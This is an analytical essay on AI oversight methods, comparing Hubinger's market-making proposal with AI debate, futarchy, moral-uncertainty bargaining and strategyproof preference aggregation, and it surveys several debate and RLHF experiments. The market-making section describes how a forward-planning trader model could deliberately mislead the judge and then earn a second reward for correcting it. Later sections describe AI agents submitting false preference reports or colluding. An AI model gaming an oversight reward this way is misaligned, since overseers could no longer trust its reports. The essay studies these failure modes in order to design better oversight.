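Markets that forecast use prices to collect knowledge. In a prediction market, a share might pay $1 if a drug wins approval and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks approval is 80% likely will buy at 50 cents, which pushes the price up. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *AI safety via market making* adapts this idea to AI oversight by replacing the two opponents in AI debate with a market maker and a trader.

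Suppose a curator has to judge whether the Cézanne is genuine. The market maker, an AI model, predicts the probability the curator will give after hearing everything relevant. Say it starts at 70%. The trader, a second AI model, then looks for the argument that would move that prediction most, in either direction. It might point out that the paint contains a pigment nobody sold until after Cézanne's death, and the market maker might drop to 15%. The trader might then show that a restorer added the pigment later, and the market maker might go back up to 65%. They continue until nothing the trader can write changes the prediction. The curator then reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

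Training scores both models at every step. If the curator ends at probability *p* and the market maker had predicted *m*, its penalty is

−p log m − (1 − p) log(1 − m)

which is smallest when *m* equals *p*. The trader earns the size of the change it causes in the market maker's prediction. A market maker that could foresee the restorer would do better to allow for that evidence from the start. After training, the developer discards the trader and keeps the market maker, which should by then be able to give the final answer straight away.

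The reward imitates the profit a trader makes by moving the price in a real market. If shares in "genuine" cost 50 cents and a trader has an argument that will raise their price to 80 cents, $100 buys 200 shares that will soon be worth $160. A price that has stopped moving suggests that nobody has such an argument left.

The trader has to be myopic, meaning that it cares only about its reward for the current step. A trader that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces, or mislead the curator first and collect a second reward for correcting the mistake. Hubinger counts this requirement as an advantage over debate. A debater has to plan within a debate but must not plan across several debates, and it may be hard to tell by inspecting a model where its planning stops. Checking that a model doesn't plan at all should be easier. He would also let the trader question earlier versions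 of itself and inspect their internal workings, so that it could earn a reward for exposing its own lies.

Unlike debate, market making has no winner. One trader argues for whichever side will move the prediction, so in the ideal case the final prediction reflects every argument that could persuade the person, including those that neither of two debaters would choose. Like debate, though, market making will settle on a false answer if a false argument convinces the person and no reply reverses its effect.

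Market making may also need much longer arguments than debate. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *AI safety via market making*, using the complexity classes from the original case for debate. The person in a market has to reach the answer from the arguments shown, which corresponds to NP, while a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, so debate can reach PSPACE. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the person can add only two at a time. Debaters can halve the list ten times to reach a single disputed number, but in the market the person would need to see 1,023 additions.

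The trader could shorten the argument by citing the market maker's own predictions for each half of the list. This is safe only if every answer rests on simpler ones. Otherwise two false answers can support each other, as when 2 + 5 = 8 is used to prove that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Linked choices create many such circles. For example, one could argue that the Gallery should have the Bellows because it is getting the Renoir, and the Renoir because it is getting the Bellows. Neither question is simpler, so the market maker would have to predict the person's view of complete packages. Hubinger's extended version allows this because its market maker can predict any written answer as well as a probability.

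### A test of market making

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version on existing language models, without training them for it and without human participants. The market maker gave a judgment, its reasons and a number from 0 to 1. The trader wrote an argument to shift that number as far as possible, and the market maker judged again. This continued until the last three numbers lay within 0.2 of one another, up to a maximum of ten judgments. The market maker was both forecaster and judge, and the researchers compared the accuracy of its last judgment with that of its first.

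The experiments used 16 models on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, Scruples covers everyday moral dilemmas from online forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge. The other two, on basic moral intuitions and justice, come from a collection called ETHICS. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Questions | Qwen models | GPT models | Llama models |
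|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +2.7 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +6.1 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +6.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, moral intuitions | +6.1 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | +10.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Results vary widely among the models behind each average. On the justice questions, three middle-sized Qwen models gained between 18 and 20 points each, while the largest gained less than half a point. Llama's average gain of 5 points on TruthfulQA comes mostly from one model that gained 17. The figure of −1.0 for the GPT models on justice appears to be an error. The five individual results average −0.3, and the average is −1.0 without GPT-4.1 nano, the only one that improved.

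Gho and colleagues suggest that middle-sized models gain most because they can follow an argument but are still uncertain enough to change their answers. That would limit the method's value for overseeing the strongest systems. They also report that market making's accuracy was at best 8% higher than debate's, and that debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point.

The comparison with a first answer doesn't separate the trader's effect from that of longer thinking, since a model that reconsidered its answer nine times on its own might also have improved. The same model always played both roles, so the test doesn't show what happens when a strong trader faces a weaker market maker, which is the case that matters for oversight. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and used only questions that reduce to one of two labels. Even the ethics questions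 had an official answer, unlike the hospital's choice or the division of the paintings.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government in which people vote on what they want and markets forecast which policies will achieve it. Voters, or their representatives, first choose a measure of success, such as the number of healthy years that people in the district will live over the next decade. Whenever somebody suggests a policy, traders bet in one market on how high the measure will be if the government adopts the policy, and in another on how high it will be if the government doesn't. The government chooses the option with the higher forecast, and bets on the other option are cancelled and refunded.

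This separates values from knowledge, much as Feeding America does. The hospital's groups would still have to vote on whether a healthy year for someone with a long-term illness counts double, but they could settle that once and use the resulting measure for many decisions. Nobody would have to persuade a judge of a forecast, because traders who forecast badly lose money.

Linked questions need a market for each package. Suppose instead that one pair of markets forecasts the hospital's total points with and without the ward, and another pair does the same for the clinic. If the ward opens, the total is 21 without the clinic and 10 with it, so the price for opening the ward depends on how likely traders think the clinic is to open. That price will be higher than the price for not opening the ward as long as traders put the clinic's chance below 59%. The price for opening the clinic will likewise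 be the higher of its pair as long as they put the ward's chance below 50%. If traders in each pair wrongly expect the other service not to open, the hospital opens both and gets only 10 points. Four markets, one for each package, would avoid this. Twenty linked questions would need more than a million markets, most with hardly any trade, though AI traders might be cheap enough to take part in many of them.

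Even a busy market can mislead when its bets depend on a decision. Suppose the district scores 90 in an ordinary year, or 92 if it has the ward. In an epidemic it scores 50, or 60 with the ward. The ward helps in both cases, but it is expensive, and traders know that the board will open it only if its doctors expect an epidemic. The price for "ward opens" will then be 60 and the price for "ward stays closed" will be 90. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who read the difference as the effect of the ward would conclude that opening it lowers the district's score by 30 points. The prices combine the ward's effect with the effect of the conditions that lead the board to open it. The problem mostly goes away if the board commits itself to following the prices, but then it can't use what its doctors learn.

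Void bets also let traders lie about an option that won't be chosen without losing money. Suppose prices stand at 70 for the ward and 90 for the clinic, and one trader knows that the true figures are 90 and 95. If the trader corrects both prices, the hospital rightly opens the clinic, and the trader gains at most 5 points on each clinic share. If the trader corrects the ward's price but pushes the clinic's down to 85, the hospital opens the ward. The trader can then gain up to 20 points on each ward share, and loses nothing on the false bets against the clinic because the market cancels them. Other traders may push the clinic's price back up, but only if they know enough about the clinic to notice that the price is too low.

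Economists' usual remedy for both problems is to make a few decisions at random. Traders then have to consider every option carefully, because any of them might be chosen. If traders are paid only for their forecasts about the random decisions, the board's private information no longer affects the price. A charity making thousands of similar grants could accept a few random choices, but a hospital board would have to risk building the wrong ward to get honest forecasts.

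## Whether a value question has a right answer or only acceptable terms

Even with honest forecasts, the hospital board would not know whether a healthy year for someone with a long-term illness should count double. If that question has a right answer, debate has an advantage over bargaining and voting, because an argument could show that one answer has better reasons behind it. When two museums trade paintings, they show only that each prefers the trade, and a majority vote shows only which side is larger. But if there is no right answer, the judge's verdict has no more authority than anyone else's preference, and what matters is whether the people affected can accept the outcome.

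### Reasoning from shared purposes

Fuller described a third area of rational discourse, besides logic and matters of fact, in which people work out what their shared purposes imply. Suppose someone proposes keeping all the Timken paintings in a dark vault, where they would last longest. Both museums exist to show pictures to the public, so both have a reason to reject the proposal, whatever else they disagree about. This kind of reasoning cannot settle questions on which their purposes diverge, such as which museum should hang the Renoir.

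The hospital's groups might share the purpose of treating those in greatest need. Debaters could then argue about whether thirty years of illness is a greater need than an urgent operation. To choose the clinic, they would only have to establish that the right weight for group 2 is above one and a half, not its exact value.

Some debate systems have the shared purpose built in. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an adjudicator scores each challenge and rebuttal from 0 to 1 against an ethical system chosen in advance. The criteria include whether debaters apply the system's principles consistently. This method can test reasoning within a moral tradition, but it can't be used to choose between traditions.

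A right answer also need not be right for everyone. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) define it as the answer a person would give if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Debate is meant to approximate it by having opponents supply missing facts and point out biases. Irving and Askell doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, and they expect individuals and cultures to go on disagreeing even after ideal reflection. When a question depends on such a disagreement, they want an AI system to choose something reasonable on either view, or to wait while people deliberate further. They think waiting is usually safe, but all three of the hospital's groups would lose by it.

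Irving and Askell wanted researchers to test debate on real people, including on value-laden questions. Language models could not yet argue well in 2019, so people would play the debaters as well as the judge. They suspected that debate makes good judges better and badly biased ones worse, and only experiments could show which kind of judge most people are.

Experiments on debate normally need a known answer so that researchers can tell whether the debate found it. Irving and Askell suggest testing for bias when there is no known answer. In an earlier study, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, some under white-sounding names and some under African American-sounding names, and the name affected who got a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have hired, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so researchers could check whether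 a debate reduces its influence.

### Terms that people can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) thought that free people who reason carefully will still disagree about religion and morality, partly because they weigh the same considerations differently and have lived different lives. On this view, people should look for fair terms for living together that each can accept without giving up their own convictions, rather than wait for the disagreement to end. The contractualism of Levine and colleagues applies a similar idea to AI systems. On this view, bargaining, mediation and voting are better ways to settle value questions than a judge's verdict, because the affected people can say what they will accept.

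However, people also disagree about which terms are fair. The hospital's groups could have one vote each, votes in proportion to need, or a bargain that starts from opening neither facility, and someone has to give reasons for choosing one of these. A defender of fair terms can reply that people who disagree about the ward may still share the purpose of settling matters peacefully, and can reason about what that requires. But this is Fuller's third area again, so the two positions differ less over whether people can reason about values than over how far people's shared purposes extend.

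### Bargaining and voting among moral theories

A middle position is that a value question may have a right answer, but nobody should be certain they have found it. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true can imagine representatives of each theory bargaining or voting over what to do.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30% to a theory that also counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% to one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The last 20% goes to a rule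 against eating pork, which permits the linguine and the curry.

If Kira follows her most likely theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. In the parliament, delegates negotiate before they vote. They believe that a lottery will decide, with each dish's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large party has a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact the dish with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk that a lottery picks a dish almost nobody wanted. Kira can mislead the delegates this way because they are imaginary. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

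Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash's rule instead. With two theories, the person picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Here *u* is an option's value according to a theory, *d* is the value of the fallback and *p* is the person's confidence in the theory. Suppose the hospital's director is 60% confident that all three groups should count equally and 40% confident that group 2 should count double.

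| Package | Equal weights | Group 2 counts double |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 21 | 27 |
| B only | 19 | 29 |
| Neither | 8 | 12 |

If the fallback is to open neither facility, opening only A gives the two theories gains of 13 and 15, and opening only B gives them 11 and 17. The formula scores these options at about 13.8 and 13.1, so the director opens A, the ward. The two theories' points need not be comparable, just as two people's need not be in an ordinary bargain.

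The result depends on the fallback, however. Two museums that fail to agree will end up with a particular outcome, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if two moral theories failed to agree. One of their suggestions is to use as the fallback the worst value each theory gives to any option still in serious contention. In the hospital's case, that is 19 for equal weights and 27 for double. Either project on its own then gives one of the theories no gain, and the rule recommends a lottery with a 60% chance of opening the ward.

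Another problem bears directly on interdependent choices. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She is evenly split between a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. The table lists the utilitarian values first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
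|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each, which gives an expected value of 0 under both theories. If they bargain over both choices at once, each concedes the choice that matters less to it. Jenny then lets two people die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, a combination worth 9 under both theories. She does better by settling the choices together even though her preferences are separable under either theory. Newberry and Ord note that a moral parliament that takes decisions one at a time can likewise produce a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. Putting a lifetime of decisions to a single vote would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. The parliament's majorities can also form a cycle,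 as in a vote among people.

The main alternative to bargaining averages the values that the theories assign to each option, weighted by the person's confidence in each theory. It handles separate choices consistently but needs a common scale for the theories. It can also let an unlikely theory determine the choice if the stakes are enormous under that theory. About 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, so someone almost sure that insects feel nothing might still have to spend their life helping them. Bargaining is less prone to this problem, though not immune.

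Bargaining also seems to explain why donors who are unsure about their values divide their money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant say in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, giving each cause a share that reflects their confidence in it. But when the value a theory assigns rises in proportion to the money spent, Nash's rule ranks staking the whole budget on a weighted coin equally with dividing it, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that many of these donors would be indifferent between the two. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of averaging in their 2019 draft, but left the question open in the version they later published.

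The method suits one person's doubts better than a dispute between people. The director's 60% and 40% confidence levels affect the decision much as a manager's chosen weights would, and group 2 may not accept the director's confidence as a reason to lose the clinic.

### Debates about contested facts

Recent experiments show that debate can help people who start with opposed beliefs judge claims more accurately, at least when the claims are about facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and answered the judge's questions. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to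 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points, while the single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself over 100 claims about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy across all participants from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it. When the researchers pooled several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate brought no further gain.

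AI judges were less reliable. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This fits Irving and Askell's suspicion that debate makes weak judges worse, although not every result matched the judge's strength.

Experts could check whether each of these claims was true. Facts like these matter to many value questions, so a debate that corrects factual mistakes is useful. But the safety case by Buhl and colleagues left out value judgments, and these experiments give no reason to include them.

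### Debates about moral questions

Even when a question has no known right answer, researchers can test whether repeated debates lead to the same verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates between four language models on 145 moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged each question 24 times. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favored the same side, compared with about 58% expected from coin tosses.

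The judge's consistency may not show convergence, because the judge was always the same model and the researchers think its prior beliefs played a large part. A judge that ignored every argument would have been perfectly consistent. When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favour whoever spoke second, which has nothing to do with the merits. More encouragingly for debate, the models won more often when they defended what they had said they believed beforehand, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant.

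Changing the format can change the result even more. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took the 1,000 personal disputes that had most divided users of a Reddit forum where people vote on who is to blame. Pairs of models discussed each dispute for up to four rounds and tried to agree, without a judge. When they answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes, compared with 28% to 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most likely to follow whoever had just spoken. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

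The order of speaking had such a large effect that the arguments probably don't fully explain why models reached agreement, even though the models that agreed also came to cite more of the same values. The models are old now and the researchers ran each debate only once, so newer systems may be steadier.

Agreement within a debate is weak evidence for another reason. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how far three copies of a model still made independent errors after discussing a question. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, they are worth

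3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent voters. After twelve rounds of discussion, three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 voters on questions that had initially divided them. Copies that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. These figures come from questions with reference answers, in a test that mixed knowledge, safety and morals, and from three small models. On value questions, other copies' reasoning moved the models more than their bare answers did, so the copies were not simply counting heads. They still ended up with little more than one opinion between them.

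### What moral test scores measure

Some researchers do report accuracy on moral questions. They usually take the questions from ETHICS, a collection that Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. For its questions on everyday morality, crowd workers wrote and labelled short scenarios, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped those on which labellers disagreed. They took longer scenarios from the same Reddit forum that Sachdeva and van Nuenen used, but kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed. The labels for the dilemmas in Scruples also come from that forum's votes.

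The right answer on such a test is therefore the one the labellers gave. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% when it answered ETHICS questions alone and 83.1% after three copies debated to a consensus. Even a much larger gain would have shown only that debate brought the model's answers closer to the labellers'. The same is true of the gains from market making on ETHICS and Scruples.

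The test can catch mistakes where almost everyone agrees, because an AI system that disagrees there is probably wrong. But ETHICS excludes disputed cases, and those are the ones for which people need a procedure. If disputed cases were labelled with the majority's view, a debate that persuaded people of the minority's view would count as a failure, even if the minority was right.

### Evidence that could settle the question

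One way to test whether a value question has a right answer is to see whether independent debates on it converge. The debates should use different models and speaking orders, and no judge should see another's verdict. Half the judges should start on each side, as in the COVID-19 experiment, and a comparison group should think about the question alone for just as long. If the judges who heard debates end up closer together than those who thought alone, the arguments probably caused some of the convergence. A shared bias could also bring judges together, so researchers should recruit judges from different cultures and check that irrelevant details, like the names on the résumés, don't change the verdict.

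Another test is whether people still endorse the outcome months later, when they have lived with it and heard the best objections. Immediate approval, such as people gave the Habermas Machine's statements, may reflect good wording or relief that the discussion is over. The people to ask first are those who lost. A year after the clinic opened, surgical patients who had wanted the ward might still think the debate had shown why the long-term ill should count for more. That would be good evidence that reasons can settle the question. Or they might still disagree with the weight given to the long-term ill but accept the clinic because the procedure had been fair, in which case the hospital would have found acceptable terms. The hospital would have to ask about the weight and the procedure separately, because a single question about satisfaction would get the same answer in both cases.

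## Misreporting and unequal representation

Those answers would be useful only if they were honest, and surgical patients who hoped to reverse the decision would have a reason to exaggerate their unhappiness. The hospital has the same problem when it first makes the decision. The worked example assumed that every group reports its values honestly, and without that assumption several procedures give different results.

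### What a false report can gain

Nash's bargaining rule multiplies the groups' gains over opening neither facility. Opening neither is worth 4 points to group 2, but suppose group 2 says it is worth 5.5. Its apparent gain from A only (the ward) then falls from 2 to 0.5, and its apparent gain from B only (the clinic) falls from 6 to 4.5. The product is now 6 × 0.5 × 5 = 15 for A only and 2 × 4.5 × 3 = 27 for B only, so the clinic opens. Group 2 gets 10 points instead of 6 by pretending to need an agreement less than it does.

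Group 1 can respond with a false claim of its own. If it also says that "neither" is worth 5.5, "A only" is ahead again, by 11.25 to 6.75, and group 2 has to raise its claim to about 5.8. Once both claims exceed 6, no package appears to benefit everyone, so the hospital opens neither facility and each group gets 4.

Like group 1, group 2 can gain by voting against its favourite project in the separate votes. The table shows the result of each combination of their votes and its value to group 1 and then to group 2, with group 3 voting for both projects.

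| | Group 2 votes for the clinic | Group 2 votes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 votes for the ward | Both open: 0, 0 | Ward only: 10, 6 |
| Group 1 votes against it | Clinic only: 6, 10 | Neither: 4, 4 |

Each group wants the other to cast the false vote. If both do, neither project passes, which both groups consider worse than getting either project alone. If they can't coordinate, one stable outcome is for each to vote falsely half the time, which gives each group an average of 5 points.

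A single false vote helps in this case by raising the total for all three groups from 10 to 19 or 21. Which group benefits most then depends on which one refuses to back down, regardless of who needs the ward or the clinic.

### Why a better ballot cannot rule out lying

Voting on whole packages removes that reason to lie but creates another. Suppose the groups rank the four packages, and the hospital picks the one that beats every other head to head. If no package does, it uses a Borda count. Honest rankings select "A only". But group 2 can dishonestly rank "B only" first, then "neither", then "both", and "A only" last. "A only" still beats "B only", and "B only" beats "both", but "both" now beats "A only". The majorities form a cycle, so the hospital uses the Borda count, which gives "B only" 6 points and "A only" 5, and group 2 gets its clinic.

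The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this weakness is general. Suppose at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule leaves nothing to chance. Then the only rule under which nobody can ever gain from a false ballot is a dictatorship, where one voter's favourite always wins. With two options, a false vote can only help the one the voter likes less, but once there is a third, voters may have a reason to lie, as when group 2 pretended to prefer "both" to A only.

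Each assumption suggests a way to avoid misreporting. A vote between two packages gives nobody a reason to misreport, but somebody has to choose the two packages. If the options lie along a line, such as the number of beds in a ward, and everyone prefers options nearer their own favourite, the hospital can choose the median of the reported favourites without encouraging misreporting. Packages of linked choices rarely meet these conditions. The hospital could also pick a voter at random and adopt that voter's favourite.

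Using AI to make preferences easier to collect doesn't prevent misreporting, because the theorem holds even when voters can state a complete ranking without effort. AI agents might even make false voting more common. To gain from a false vote, a voter has to forecast the other votes well and do some calculation. Few voters bother, but an agent told to get the best result for its principal might do both every time.

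### Why bargainers miss good deals

In 1983 Satterthwaite and the economist Roger Myerson proved a similar limit for trade between two parties. Suppose the Metropolitan owns the Cézanne and the Gallery may want it more. Each museum knows only its own value for the painting, the two values are independent, and either could be higher. No procedure can ensure that the painting changes hands exactly when the Gallery values it more, unless one museum expects to lose by taking part or an outsider adds money. The Gallery gains by understating its value and the Metropolitan by overstating its own, so they sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

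If each museum's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million, the best possible procedure makes the sale only when the Gallery's value is at least $2.5 million higher. On average it captures 27/32 of the possible gain, or about 84%. An AI mediator can't recover the rest, however long it takes, because any negotiation is equivalent to a program that collects both museums' reported values and simulates the negotiation, and the theorem covers all such programs.

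The theorem assumes that one side owns the painting. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners with equal shares in an asset can reliably transfer it to whoever values it most. Each partner might end up buying or selling, so no partner has a strong reason to consistently overstate or understate what the asset is worth to them. Mrs Timken's "equal shares" may therefore have made honesty easier for the museums, although the 1987 result covers a single asset, not ten linked paintings.

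AI could weaken the assumption that values are private. Each museum could let a sealed program read its visitor figures and purchase records and report only whether a sale makes sense. But a curator's fondness for a picture may not appear in any record. An agent might be able to prove that it passes on exactly what its principal told it, but the principal can still lie to the agent. Provable commitments can also make bargaining worse. If the Metropolitan's agent proves that it will refuse anything below $9 million and the Gallery would pay at most $8 million, the Gallery walks away, even if the Metropolitan would have accepted $5 million.

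### Payments that reward honesty

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments rarely balance. The hospital collected $2 million from group 1 that it couldn't safely return to the groups, whereas a sale produces a shortfall. If the Gallery values the Cézanne at $8 million and the Metropolitan values it at $5 million, the Gallery pays the $5 million in value that the Metropolitan gives up. The Metropolitan receives the $8 million in value that the Gallery gains, so somebody else has to supply the other $3 million.

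Groups can also defeat the rule by working together. Suppose groups 2 and 3 each claim that B only is worth $100 million to them. The clinic opens, and neither group pays anything, because B only would still have won if either one of them had been absent. Group 2 gains $4 million from the switch and can give $3 million to group 3, which loses only $2 million. Group 2 could do this without group 3 if it could register under two names.

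AI agents could make it easier to find partners and invent identities. Verifiable commitments would help the hospital if every agent could prove it had made no side deal, but the colluders could also use them to make sure that group 2 pays.

### Strategic raters

Training on human feedback works roughly like a Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so raters have the same incentive to lie. In the example about eating meat, the three people who wanted a reply that took a position could have got their way by pretending to prefer the refusal to the balanced reply. Average win rates would then be 60% for the reply that takes a position, 50% for the refusal and 40% for the balanced reply. The developer would struggle to catch them because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes, raters may legitimately disagree, so a preference usually has no true label.

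*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about friendliness. Reply *a* scores 0.5 on each, and reply *b* scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on friendliness. If both raters are honest, *a* wins with a total of 1 to 0.75. If the first pretends to dislike friendliness as much as the second likes it, their views on friendliness cancel out and *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5. In the worst case, one strategic rater in a large group can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

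Preventing misreporting can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, or a tenth with ten raters. Their proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As a partial remedy, they propose using the median of the raters' weights on each feature, so a rater whose weight is already above the median can't change the result by raising it further. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and if the number of raters also grows, the result approaches the best possible one. However, this guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently, so it doesn't cover choices linked by a shared budget, where more of one thing means less of another.

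Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much total welfare is lost by following a randomly chosen person's preferences, which is strategyproof, rather than maximising total welfare. The loss was 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for AI replies, 31.0% for food donation and 41.8% for trolley problems, and it was smaller where majorities were larger. They also prove that, in their model, ordinary feedback training is strategyproof if raters answer without random error, because raters then can't exaggerate through their labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead study noisy labels, where raters can exaggerate by changing how often they choose each reply.

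Planners rely on reports too. Suppose three hospital departments say they need 10, 20 and 60 beds, and the planner will give them all the same number. The average is 30, but the third department can raise it to 60 by claiming to need 150. The median stays at 20 as long as that department claims at least 20, but it fits the honest figures less well, with a total squared error of 1,700 instead of 1,400. A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting. For formulas with *d* adjustable coefficients, Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* that the best deterministic strategyproof rule can have up to *d* + 1 times the squared error of the ordinary least-squares fit. If people mind an error in proportion to its size, a randomized rule can bring that factor below 2.

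People do act on these incentives. Huang and colleagues cite store managers at the clothing chain Zara, who often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce, and a laboratory study in which people misreported more under ordinary regression than under a strategyproof method.

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without changing what the developer maximises. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, simulated two groups with different aims for a Llama 2 model, such as harmlessness and humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by claiming to dislike what the other group wanted. With payments of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves type, honesty was best in every case they tested. Calculating exact payments requires extra training runs. The developer can avoid these by using models saved during the main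 run, but honesty is then no longer strictly guaranteed. The method also works only when the developer maximises a sum, so it can't remove the incentive to lie under Nash's rule, which maximises a product.

Developers could also base a rater's pay on how the rater's answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such schemes as a way to get honest opinions when nobody can observe the truth. These schemes suit hired raters better than groups like the hospital's, whose members may care more about the result than the fee.

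*The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly influence which of an AI system's outputs shape its later training. In this setting, neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the other reports.

### Unequal influence

*The Battling Influencers Game* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows how exaggeration interacts with unequal power. Several organisations supply training data, and the model ends up at a weighted average of the positions they report. Suppose positions run from 0 to 6, and two organisations with equal weight want 2 and 5. Each exaggerates to offset the other until they report 0 and 6, and the model ends up at 3. If the first reported 2 honestly and the second still reported 6, the model would end up at 4. The paper proves that when every organisation wants a different position, all but at most one exaggerate as far as possible in any stable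 outcome. If the first organisation in the example had three times the weight of the second, it could report about 0.7 and get the 2 it wanted.

Strategyproof rules protect people with weak agents, because a cleverer agent can't gain by misreporting. Bargaining offers no such protection, and people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly failed to notice their losses. Voting gives everyone an equal ballot, but a better agent will know when a false ballot would get its user a better outcome.

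*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) suggests that uncertainty can also deter lying. In its model, a planner combines each agent's report with information from other agents, so the agent can't tell whether overstating or understating would help. An agent that wants to avoid regretting either mistake does best to be honest. But an agent that acts on a single best guess still misreports, and AI agents that forecast well may do the same.

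### What takes the place of an opponent

Debaters can also mislead, even with true statements, but debate rewards each of them for exposing the other. On a question of fact, such as whether the Cézanne is a forgery, the judge doesn't need to know what anyone wants. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) similarly shows that competition between models with different faults can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned model would, although the result assumes that the models play the equilibrium of a very complex game.

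A judge choosing between the hospital's packages needs to know what the groups want. If group 2 says "neither" is worth 5.5, an opponent can call the claim self-serving but can't prove it false without evidence, such as how many patients now travel elsewhere for treatment. The same evidence would be equally useful to a bargainer or a planner.

In bargaining, group 1 has a reason to challenge group 2's lie because it loses 4 points as a result. It can demand evidence, or refuse the clinic and offer only the ward, which is better than nothing even by group 2's false figures. But group 1 may find it easier to exaggerate in return, and it has no reason to expose a lie that hurts only group 3. Mediation makes challenges harder because the parties speak to the mediator in confidence, so nobody else can dispute what they say. Secret ballots deliberately prevent challenges to protect voters from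 pressure. Large elections rely instead on the low chance that a single false vote will change the result.

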